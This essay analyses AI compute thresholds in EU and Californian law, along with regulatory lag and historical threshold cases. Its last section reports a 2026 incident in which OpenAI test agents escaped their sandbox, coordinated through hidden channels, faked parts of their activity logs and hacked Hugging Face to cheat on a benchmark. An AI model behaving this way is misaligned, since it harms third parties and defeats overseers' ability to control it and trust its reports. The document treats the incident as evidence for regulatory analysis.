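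Developers announced about two such models a month in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. Even if that pace had not increased after June 2025, the total would reach about 117 by the end of 2028, which is within the low end of Kumar and Manning's forecast range. More recent reporting suggests that the pace is rising. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold within months.

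The forecasts for 10^26 look less reliable. Only two models on Epoch AI's list have estimates that high: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, a figure Epoch AI labels speculative. Reaching about 30 models by the start of 2027 would take very rapid growth, and Sam McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 is some evidence against it. No public count is recent enough to confirm or rule out that growth.

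Clark predicted in 2024 that the EU would have to regulate "far more companies/AI systems" than it expected when it drafted the law. This was a good prediction about systems, since only four of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra) had been announced when negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023. The prediction about companies is harder to judge because Clark didn't say how many the EU expected. The list covers twelve developers, including the Saudi oil company Aramco, and Mistral is the only European one. Clark had guessed that Mistral Large was above the threshold, and Epoch AI's estimate puts it just above.

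### Catching too many and too few

A regulator could hire more staff to handle the growing number of models above the threshold, but that would not address the capable models that efficiency gains are moving below it. The same threshold can therefore be too low to keep the number of covered models manageable and too high to cover all the dangerous ones.

Two models show this at the EU's threshold. Inflection-2, from November 2023, used almost exactly 10^25 operations and is on Epoch AI's list. DeepSeek-R1 is not on the list, although it was far more capable than Inflection-2 and among the strongest reasoning models in the world when it came out in January 2025. Neither model is known to have caused the kind of disaster these laws are meant to prevent. Still, a regulator with time to examine only one should have chosen R1, but following the threshold would have meant examining Inflection-2.

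The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published in August 2026, criticizes the American laws for the same reason. It calls over-inclusion "a compliance tax" on developers whose models are far from posing a catastrophic risk, and adds that a special regime loses focus when it covers hundreds of systems. It also notes that two models with identical capabilities can fall under different rules because one developer trained from scratch and the other distilled an existing model.

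Moving the threshold makes one of these errors worse. If the EU had raised its threshold to 10^26 in mid-2025, 23 of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list with a numerical estimate would have dropped out. These included Inflection-2, but also GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were among the best models available. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch R1 would have brought in many weaker models that had used as much compute or more. A frontier-relative threshold has the same problem. It rises every year to keep the number of covered models manageable, so it stops covering models that still have dangerous abilities.

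The harm from over-inclusion depends on what the law requires. If developers above the threshold only have to file a notice and run some standard tests, a few dozen unnecessary filings are acceptable for the sake of catching one dangerous model. But if they have to pay for outside audits and maintain security against foreign intelligence services, the cost could keep a small company from training its model at all. Heim and Koessler's advice to attach only light duties to a crude measure therefore becomes more important as more models cross the threshold.

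### The same duties at 10^26 and 10^28

The British lifeboat table also required no more of a 46,000-ton ship than of a 10,000-ton one. AI laws have a similar gap above their highest compute threshold. At the projected prices above, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $51 million and a run of 10^28 about $5.1 billion. If one large company trained both models, California's SB 53 would require the same kinds of report and the same risk plan for each. Its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would be about 2 per cent of the smaller run's cost and 0.02 per cent of the larger's.

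Laws that scale their duties mostly do so by company size. California, New York and Illinois reserve their heaviest requirements for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in the US House of Representatives, keeps the 10^26 definition but adds a lower revenue tier. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, a company counts as a "frontier developer" only if its revenue exceeds $50 million, and as a "large frontier developer" above $500 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft's penalties can reach $1 million a day, so they grow with the length of a violation.

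The EU is the exception because its duties increase with compute. Light duties start at about 10^23 operations and heavier ones at 10^25, but there is no higher threshold.

This fault is less serious than the one in the lifeboat table, because a duty to assess risk can require more of a company when its model is more dangerous. But under SB 53 the company decides what is enough, much as Chalmers, the Board of Trade's adviser, relied on shipowners to carry more boats than the law required.

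### Sacks and Anthropic on the 10^25 line

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026), a proposal aimed mainly at the US federal government, would set the compute threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. A bill version leaked that October, and on 17 October David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked it on X in a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" Sacks wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the post.

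Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei had called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said the threshold was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations of leading models. On this view, the costs would fall on smaller firms and independent developers, while wealthier companies could absorb them more easily, so a safety law written by Anthropic would also protect it from competition.

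Compliance has fixed costs, and 10^25 operations is no longer an exceptional amount of compute. But the framework covers a developer only if it trains models above that threshold and also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up below both financial thresholds would have no duties under the framework, however much compute it used. SB 53 protects such a start-up less, despite its higher compute threshold, because anyone who trains a model above 10^26 operations must file release and incident reports.

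The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* names only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as companies the framework would cover. That list is probably too short, because Nvidia and ByteDance have also trained models above 10^25 FLOP and could easily spend $1 billion a year on AI research. But these companies are all very large, and they don't make up "most of Silicon Valley".

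Sacks was attacking the bill, not the policy framework. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, describing the bill as "a translation of those ideas into legislative language". If the bill kept both of the framework's financial tests, Sacks's warning about small developers is wrong for now, but if it dropped them he has a strong case, because a bill with only the compute test would reach a new group of companies every year.

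Safety advocates criticized the same draft as too weak. The draft would let the Commerce Secretary ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, but critics thought the government would have to prove too much. They also objected to how far it would override state laws. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic agreed to revise it. The changes Cimino promised on state law addressed these critics' objections rather than those of Sacks.

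Sacks and Anthropic judge the threshold by different standards. Sacks compares it with the largest models, and by that standard it is too low, though perhaps by less than he says. The highest estimate on Epoch AI's list is 4.6 × 10^26, and McCandlish put most of Anthropic's 2026 models below 10^26. Anthropic says it based its thresholds on what it takes to train a potentially dangerous model. By that standard, the threshold should fall as methods improve, and the framework suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually be needed.

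The word "eventually" is the most important part of Sacks's post, because more companies cross financial thresholds over time too. The framework adjusts its $500 million figure for inflation, but AI revenues are growing much faster than prices. Anthropic, which had $433 million of computing costs in 2023, was probably too small that year to be covered by its own proposal. A company can therefore be below the financial threshold while it trains an important model and far above it three years later. Anthropic proposes that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year.

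## Why the numbers are not revised in time

Anthropic proposes a yearly review, which helps only if somebody acts on the result. In 1911, Britain's Board of Trade asked its advisers to revise the lifeboat table, but it had still not changed the table when the Titanic sank. Regulatory lag is the time between a change in a technology and the matching change in the rules. Scholars disagree about its causes, and their explanations call for different remedies.

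### Four explanations of regulatory lag

David Collingridge described the best-known difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government can easily change its course but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and change is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission that, in the early days of the motor car, thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. If he is right, early rules will be poor guesses and later corrections will meet resistance. He advised governments to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse.

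Writers on AI now call much the same problem the "evidence dilemma". GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes it as a choice between acting early, which may entrench ineffective policies, and waiting, which may leave society exposed. It presents California's SB 53 as an attempt to ease the dilemma by making companies produce evidence that later laws can use.

The first half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on, fits compute thresholds well, since nobody in October 2023 knew what a model trained with 10^26 operations could do. The second half, that a technology is hard to change once it is entrenched, fits less well, because changing a number doesn't require rebuilding infrastructure and the duties attached to the American thresholds are mostly paperwork. If the thresholds are not revised, technical difficulty is probably not the reason.

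Gary Marchant, an American law professor, blames slow institutions. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), which he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert, he calls the mismatch between the pace of technology and the pace of law the "pacing problem". He argues that many laws assume technology does not change, and that legislatures, agencies and courts have been getting slower. If he is right, the lag should be worst where technology moves fastest, whoever gains or loses from the delay, and faster procedures should reduce it.

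Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, thinks the claim that law falls behind technology is too general. Most laws cope with most inventions. A ban on fraud, for example, already covers fraud committed with a chatbot. *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) identifies four situations in which new technology causes legal problems: a new activity may need its own rules, it may be unclear how existing rules apply, existing rules may cover too much or too little, or a rule may become obsolete. Her account predicts that a rule will fail if its wording depends on a fact about technology that stops being true. A compute threshold is a clear example, because it depends on a stable relationship between training compute and capability.

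The political scientist Jacob Hacker described a different cause, which he called policy drift, in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004). A rule's text stays the same, but its effect changes because the world around it has changed. People who like the new effect can keep it by blocking updates to the rule, which is much easier than winning a vote to repeal it when a bill can be stopped at many points. Hacker was writing about American social programmes, but the mechanism applies to any fixed number.

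Drift and the pacing problem can look the same from outside, since the rule stays unchanged in both cases. But a faster procedure does little against drift if opponents can still block the revision. The result then depends on whether, when nobody agrees, the old number stays or a new one takes effect automatically.

### How slow agencies are

American lawyers have argued for decades about whether federal agencies have become too slow to regulate. In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992), Thomas McGarity argued that rulemaking had "ossified" because agencies had to publish a proposal, answer comments, analyse costs and benefits, satisfy the White House and then survive a lawsuit in which judges might examine every step. An agency that has spent years getting one rule through has good reason not to reopen it, so ossification should affect revisions as well as new rules.

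Much of the evidence for this view comes from particular agencies. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst showed how the federal car-safety regulator, after losing in court, moved away from writing safety standards and towards recalling defective cars. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2012 that workplace-safety standards issued between 1981 and 2010 had taken more than seven years on average, with a range of 15 months to 19 years.

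Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the claim on a much larger scale. Their *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) used records of thousands of federal rules and found that agencies still issued many rules, fairly quickly, and that extra procedures generally did not cause serious delay. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) followed the Department of the Interior's rules from 1950 to 1990, while the procedural burden grew heavily, and found mixed and fairly weak evidence of a serious or widespread problem. Richard Pierce replied the same year, in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, that counts dominated by routine rules are weak evidence about important and contested ones.

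Both sides are probably right about the rules they studied. McGarity's supporters chose agencies known for their difficulties, which exaggerates the general problem. The Yackees' totals include many rules that hardly anyone opposed. A change to an AI threshold would be simple to draft, like a routine rule, but lobbyists would fight over it as they do over major ones. Data on how long rules take are also of little use for understanding revisions that an agency never started. The British lifeboat table, for example, went 17 years before anyone tried to extend it.

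In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010), Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen searched American environmental, health and safety programmes for what they called planned adaptation, in which a programme revises its rules as knowledge improves and also takes steps to produce that knowledge. Five of the 32 programmes they examined did both. The survey was exploratory and the sample was not random, so the proportion is only a rough guide. It still suggests that regulators seldom build in revision, even in fields where people expect the science to change.

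The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its national air-quality standards every five years. The EPA has often missed this deadline, but because the deadline is in the statute, campaigners could sue to force a decision. In the 1990s the American Lung Association won a court order that forced the agency to complete its review of the standards for airborne particles, and in 1997 the EPA set its first limits for the finest particles.

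### Thresholds that move by themselves

Some legal thresholds adjust automatically. Since 1976, American companies planning a large merger have had to notify the competition authorities first. The threshold was originally a deal worth $15 million. Congress did not change it for 24 years, while consumer prices roughly tripled, and then raised it to $50 million, slightly more than inflation required. Congress also told the Federal Trade Commission to adjust the figure every year from 2005 in line with gross national product. By 2026 the threshold had reached $133.9 million without another vote in Congress.

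Reported deals fell from 4,926 in the fiscal year 2000 to 1,187 in 2002. The end of the dot-com boom accounts for part of that fall, but the change was meant to relieve the authorities of small cases. *Stealth Consolidation* (Thomas Wollmann, 2019) compared newly exempt deals with deals that companies still had to report. Investigations of the exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between direct competitors rose sharply among them, evidently because companies had noticed the new threshold. Raising the threshold kept the caseload manageable but also let through some of the mergers that the law was meant to catch.

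The threshold for reporting cash has gone the other way. In 1972 the US Treasury required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, at a time when that sum would buy several new cars. Consumer prices rose about 7.3-fold between then and 2023, so an indexed threshold would have been:

$10,000 × 7.3 ≈ $73,000

The GAO reported in December 2024 that a threshold adjusted for inflation would have cut the number of reports by about 90 per cent. The threshold was still $10,000 in late 2025, when a group of senators introduced a bill to raise it to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation afterwards. This looks like policy drift. Because of inflation, banks must now report transactions worth a seventh of the original sum, though no legislature voted for that, and investigators who find the reports useful had no reason to ask for a change.

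Inflation took about half a century to shrink the real value of the cash threshold by a factor of 7.3. If the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured, a compute threshold loses the same ground relative to that run in about sixteen months. Occasional acts of Congress, which may be enough to keep dollar thresholds up to date, are far too slow for compute thresholds.

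Indexing a compute threshold would also be harder than indexing a dollar threshold. The merger threshold follows a statistic that a government office publishes on a fixed schedule and that merging companies can't influence. There is no official series for the size of the largest training run, and Epoch AI has to estimate many of the figures. If a law were indexed to those estimates, one company could move everyone's threshold by disclosing or withholding information about its training runs.

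Before indexing a threshold, lawmakers also have to decide whether it should rise or fall. The merger threshold is tied to gross national product and rises in nearly every year, which suits a law meant to cover deals that are large for their time. A compute threshold could rise as the largest models use more compute, or fall as a dangerous ability takes less compute to reach, and none of the present AI laws clearly chooses between the two.

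### The bank threshold that Congress raised

Revising a threshold can also loosen the rules, as happened in US banking law. After the financial crisis of 2008, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to apply stricter rules to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Banks just above the threshold complained that they were being treated like the largest Wall Street banks. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the Act is named after, agreed that $50 billion was too low. In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, but allowed the Federal Reserve to apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion where it saw a need. In 2019 the Federal Reserve chose much lighter requirements for most banks between $100 billion and $250 billion.

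Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, was one of the banks that benefited. Its parent company grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion. Regulators closed the bank the next morning, when it expected customers to ask for about $100 billion more that day.

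The Federal Reserve's own review, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, came out seven weeks later. It found that the bank's managers had failed to control basic risks, and that supervisors had not understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew or pressed it hard enough to fix the weaknesses they did find. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The review also found that the 2019 rules and the change in supervisory culture that came with them had contributed to the failure by lowering standards, adding complexity and making staff less assertive.

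Under the earlier rules, Silicon Valley Bank would have had to hold enough easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals. By the review's estimate, it would have been about 9 per cent short of that requirement in December 2022 and 17 per cent short in February 2023, so supervisors would have had a clear breach to act on. The new rules also gave growing banks long transition periods, so the bank would not have faced its first official stress test until 2024, three years after it passed $100 billion in assets.

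Whether the old threshold would have saved the bank is less clear. Barr wrote that tougher requirements might not have prevented the failure, though they would probably have made the company more resilient. The official stress tests of that period mostly assumed a recession with falling interest rates, the opposite of what happened. Randal Quarles, who had held Barr's post when the Federal Reserve wrote the 2019 rules, denied that they were to blame. Barr had long favoured stricter regulation, and the Federal Reserve's review of its own mistakes was not wholly independent. There is stronger evidence that supervisors were slow than that the threshold was decisive.

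Still, the size of the revision is hard to justify as an update. Consumer prices rose about 15 per cent between 2010 and 2018:

$50 billion × 1.15 ≈ $58 billion

Congress chose a figure more than four times that. If it had instead indexed the threshold to prices, or even to the size of the economy, Silicon Valley Bank would have been above it from 2020 until it failed. The bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, had asked Congress in 2015 to raise the threshold, arguing that banks like his posed little risk to the financial system.

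None of the four explanations of lag quite covers this case. The number did change, eight years after Congress set it, because companies with a strong interest asked for a change and hardly anyone with an equally strong interest opposed it. A stricter threshold usually benefits the general public, who don't know it exists. The same imbalance could affect AI thresholds. Whoever can revise a threshold can also raise it, and the companies just above it will push for that more persistently than anyone else.

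### The European Commission's power

The EU gave its executive body the power to change the compute threshold without new legislation. Under the AI Act's *Article 51*, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the figure of 10^25 "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act is a regulation that the Commission makes under authority from the EU's two lawmaking bodies, the European Parliament and the Council of member governments. The procedure has four main steps:

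1. The Commission drafts the change and consults experts named by the member states. It normally publishes the draft for public comment as well.
2. The Commission adopts the act and sends it to the Parliament and the Council.
3. Either body has three months to object, and can extend that period by another three.
4. If neither objects, the act takes effect.

Silence counts as consent, as under the tacit acceptance procedure for ships, so a determined Commission could change the threshold within a year. But the word "shall" obliges the Commission to act only when a change is "necessary", which the Commission itself decides, and Article 51 sets no date by which it must consider the question. Campaigners therefore cannot sue over a missed deadline, as the American Lung Association could.

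The Article also gives mixed guidance on which way to move the threshold. It mentions "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as developments to consider, but better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold and cheaper computing is a reason to raise it.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported in July 2025 that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold. The Commission planned to brief member states that September and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital rules.

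According to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), an internal document showed that the Commission had tentatively scheduled a delegated act on the threshold for 2026. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported from the same document that the Commission had put off further work on the qualitative criteria for designating models. Those criteria let the Commission designate a dangerous model below 10^25, so it was giving the threshold priority over the part of the law that could make up for the threshold's faults. By April, Bertuzzi found that the Commission had not committed to any update, although experts and governments had urged one.

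There is no sign that the Commission has acted since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated 24 November, covers that month's meetings of the AI Board, where member states are represented, and of the Act's Advisory Forum. Officials reviewed recent technical developments at both meetings, but the newsletter mentions no change to the threshold. This omission is weak evidence by itself, but a new threshold would change which companies have to comply, so a specialist publication would be unlikely to miss it. The Commission may have had more urgent work, since it spent much of the autumn questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

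Bennett Moses and Marchant explain part of this delay. The threshold depends on a technical fact that has changed, and the Commission had many other rules to write. Drift explains less, since the governments with the clearest interest wanted a revision. Bertuzzi adds that companies need to know in advance whether the law will apply to them. A threshold that changes every year is harder to plan for, so a regulator that values predictability has a legitimate reason to wait.

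### How California gave up its power to revise

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, *SB 1047*, would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to update the definition of covered models by regulation, first by 1 January 2027 and then every year. A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve the regulations. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, saying in his veto message that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself" (quoted in Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, July 2025).

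The July version of SB 53 similarly allowed the Attorney General to issue regulations redefining "large developer", the term that then determined who the bill covered. The first update was due by January 2027 and others could follow each year. If the Attorney General did nothing, the threshold of 10^26 operations would remain.

The limited scope of this power mattered more than its schedule. If the Attorney General concluded that smaller developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the bill required a report to the legislature with a proposal. Bringing those developers under the law would have taken a new statute. The power could therefore have kept the threshold in step with the largest models, but it could not have extended the law to small models made dangerous by efficiency gains.

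Legislators removed the power before the final vote. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists this among a dozen changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Other changes on the list dropped independent audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed it unless legislators amended it.

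The committee gives that reason for the changes as a whole but gives none specific to the Attorney General's power. Companies may have feared that an elected prosecutor would widen the law after they had accepted it, but the July limits already ruled out much of that. Legislators may also have wanted to keep control of a politically important definition. Whatever the motive, the change returned the decision to a process in which opponents have many more opportunities to block it, the condition that Hacker's theory associates with drift.

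The law requires yearly advice on its definitions instead of granting the power to revise them. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as published by Public.Law, the state's Department of Technology must consider each year whether to recommend changes to the definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer the law covers. The department must send its first recommendations to the legislature by 1 January 2027, but the legislature can ignore them.

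The department's instructions favour keeping a compute threshold. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training compute does well on all three counts. The department must also adopt any federal definition as far as that serves the law's purposes, and the draft Great American AI Act would keep 10^26. The law requires a definition that covers models "at the frontier" rather than dangerous models. A department that followed that wording closely would be more likely to recommend raising the number than lowering it.

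The California Department of Technology accepted public comments through an online form until 1 June 2026, but it still has to give the legislature its recommendations. As of August, the entry in the state's register of official reports, State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed nothing filed. The state has meanwhile published broader proposals, which are summarised in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

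Suppose that the department recommends a new threshold on time and the legislature passes it in 2027. Californian statutes normally take effect on the following 1 January, so the new number would apply from January 2028, about 19 months after the public sent in its comments. On the trends used above, with the largest run growing 4.6-fold a year and efficiency improving by the cautious factor of 3, the changes over that period would be:

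4.6^1.58 ≈ 11

3^1.58 ≈ 5.7

The largest training run would be about eleven times as large as when the comments closed, and a given capability would need less than a fifth of the compute. The legislature could act faster with an urgency bill, but that needs a two-thirds majority in both houses. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, calls SB 53 "designed to evolve," but its warning that nothing guarantees the thresholds will keep pace is better founded.

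President Biden's executive order also provided for revision. It required the Secretary of Commerce to define the models covered and update that definition regularly, and it set the threshold at 10^26 until the Secretary issued a definition. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule that kept the same number, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order.

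| Law or bill | Who could change the compute threshold | What a change requires | Deadline | Has the number moved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Secretary of Commerce | A new definition from the department | None; "on a regular basis" | No; order revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | A delegated act, with no objection from Parliament or Council | None | No sign of a change by late November 2026 |
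| SB 1047 | Government Operations Agency | Yearly regulations, approved by a new board | 1 January 2027 | Bill vetoed |
| SB 53, July 2025 version | Attorney General | A regulation | 1 January 2027, but optional | Legislators removed the power |
| SB 53 as enacted | Legislature | A new statute | For the advice only: 1 January 2027, then yearly | No |

No government appears to have used any of these powers to move a compute threshold. California's first recommendations are not yet due, so it is too early to call that a failure there. The EU has been able to change its threshold since August 2024, and its officials had a revision on their list for this year. The threshold of 10^25 operations dates from the political agreement of December 2023, when the largest known training runs were only a few times larger.

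## How California's compute-based law met the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, six months after California's SB 53 took effect, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but state officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report this one. Critics took that decision as proof that the law was too narrow. The decision is evidence against compute thresholds only if the law's threshold of 10^26 operations was the reason for it.

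### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion in which an autonomous AI system accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. By then, the company had told law enforcement and had found no tampering with the models users download, but it did not yet know whose AI was responsible.

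Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. It had been testing internally how well they could hack, with reduced safeguards to measure the most they could do. The test environment was supposed to have no direct internet access, but the models got out and searched Hugging Face's systems for the answers to the test.

OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. Many copies of the model, working as separate agents, found unauthorised ways to exchange messages. Agents had begun doing this during training in May. An OpenAI team noticed some of it late that month, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp its significance. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 10 and 12 July, and OpenAI began stopping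 the test runs on 19 July, after its own monitoring raised an alarm. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

OpenAI found no purpose behind the attack beyond cheating on the test. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Some agents declined to take part and called the hacking unethical. OpenAI still described the incident as a "warning shot", because agents had worked together to get around technical controls and taken dangerous actions that nobody had ordered.

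### What SB 53 makes reportable

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, stated that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Neither remark mentions training compute. The threshold Snow meant was evidently the law's definition of a critical safety incident. The text of the law, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lists four kinds:

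| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The July incident |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | No reported death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No reported harm near the law's scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt |
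| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents hid messages and faked parts of their activity logs, but the state did not treat the incident as reportable |

The first three clearly don't apply. The deception clause is harder to dismiss because it requires no injury. It excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites this exclusion as part of the reason OpenAI had no duty to report. But "this behavior" means deceiving the developer, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking against assigned targets. It neither wanted nor expected the agents to evade its controls. The unauthorised messages had also begun in training, outside any evaluation.

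The clause also requires that the deception show "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could argue that agents looking for test answers were far from causing 50 deaths. Its critics could reply with the company's own statement that such capabilities make loss-of-control incidents possible. A court might decide either way, and the state has not publicly explained how it applied the clause. Its conclusion is reasonable but less obvious than the press coverage suggests.

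SB 53 also requires more than incident reports. A large developer's risk plan must cover the chance that a model used internally gets around oversight, and the company must regularly send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of such risks. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if the company breaks its own plan. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, thought it "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Attorney General Rob Bonta did not need an incident report to investigate OpenAI or subpoena it. He opened the investigation in September and served the subpoena later, as Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

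### Whether the models were above the compute threshold

The 10^26 threshold could have been a separate reason the law did not apply. SB 53 requires reports only of incidents that involve frontier models and encourages reports for smaller ones. If OpenAI trained both models involved with fewer than 10^26 operations, it would have had no duty to report even if the attack had killed someone.

OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model. It describes the research model as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that also took part, so both may well be on the same side of the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Sam McCandlish has said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less compute than that, so a leading model could plausibly fall below the threshold, but his statement is not evidence about OpenAI's models.

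Commentators disagreed from the beginning about whether any existing model met the threshold. Brookings said none did, because the threshold was several orders of magnitude above current training runs. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that a few models already exceeded it, and Epoch AI's list supports that account. Brookings was certainly wrong about the size of the gap, since several 2023 models were already within a factor of ten of the threshold.

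The July incident is therefore weak evidence about compute thresholds. California would have reached the same conclusion with a threshold of 10^25 or even 10^23, because the definition of an incident would not have changed. A fair test of the threshold would need an incident that met the definition and involved a model known to be below 10^26. Nobody has reported one, which is only slightly reassuring because companies choose what to disclose. When KQED reported on the attack in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. Meta has since disclosed one.

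SB 53's whistleblower protections depend less on a particular model's compute than the law's reporting duties do. They use a separate definition of a critical safety incident, which covers any general-purpose model at a company that has trained or begun to train a model above 10^26 operations. An employee at such a company who reports a catastrophic danger from a smaller model is legally protected, even though the company has no duty to report an incident involving that model.

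### Wiener's claim about SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. He told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the July incident because there were several ways to trigger it. The two measures compare as follows:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, or large fine-tuned versions of such models | More than 10^26 operations |
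| Incidents to report | Events that demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of controls | The four kinds above |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Outside audits | Yearly | None required |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |

Wiener has a good case on the definition of an incident. OpenAI's agents acted in ways nobody had asked for, and its controls failed badly. To count as an incident under SB 1047, an event had to increase the risk of critical harm, whereas SB 53 mostly requires the harm itself. OpenAI could still have argued that the attack did not demonstrably increase the risk of mass casualties or of damage on the scale the bill specified, but its position would have been weaker than under SB 53.

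His claim is less secure on the models. SB 1047 used the same compute threshold as SB 53 and added a cost test, so it covered fewer newly trained models. At the price projected earlier, about $51 million for 10^26 operations, a developer would have spent $100 million only at about:

(100 ÷ 51) × 10^26 ≈ 2 × 10^26 operations

A model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations would then have been subject to SB 53 but not to SB 1047. A California Assembly analysis gives a lower threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning, which applied only when the developer started from a model that SB 1047 already covered. These thresholds would still have applied in July 2026, according to ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Without OpenAI's compute and cost figures, nobody outside the company can confirm that SB 1047 would have applied.

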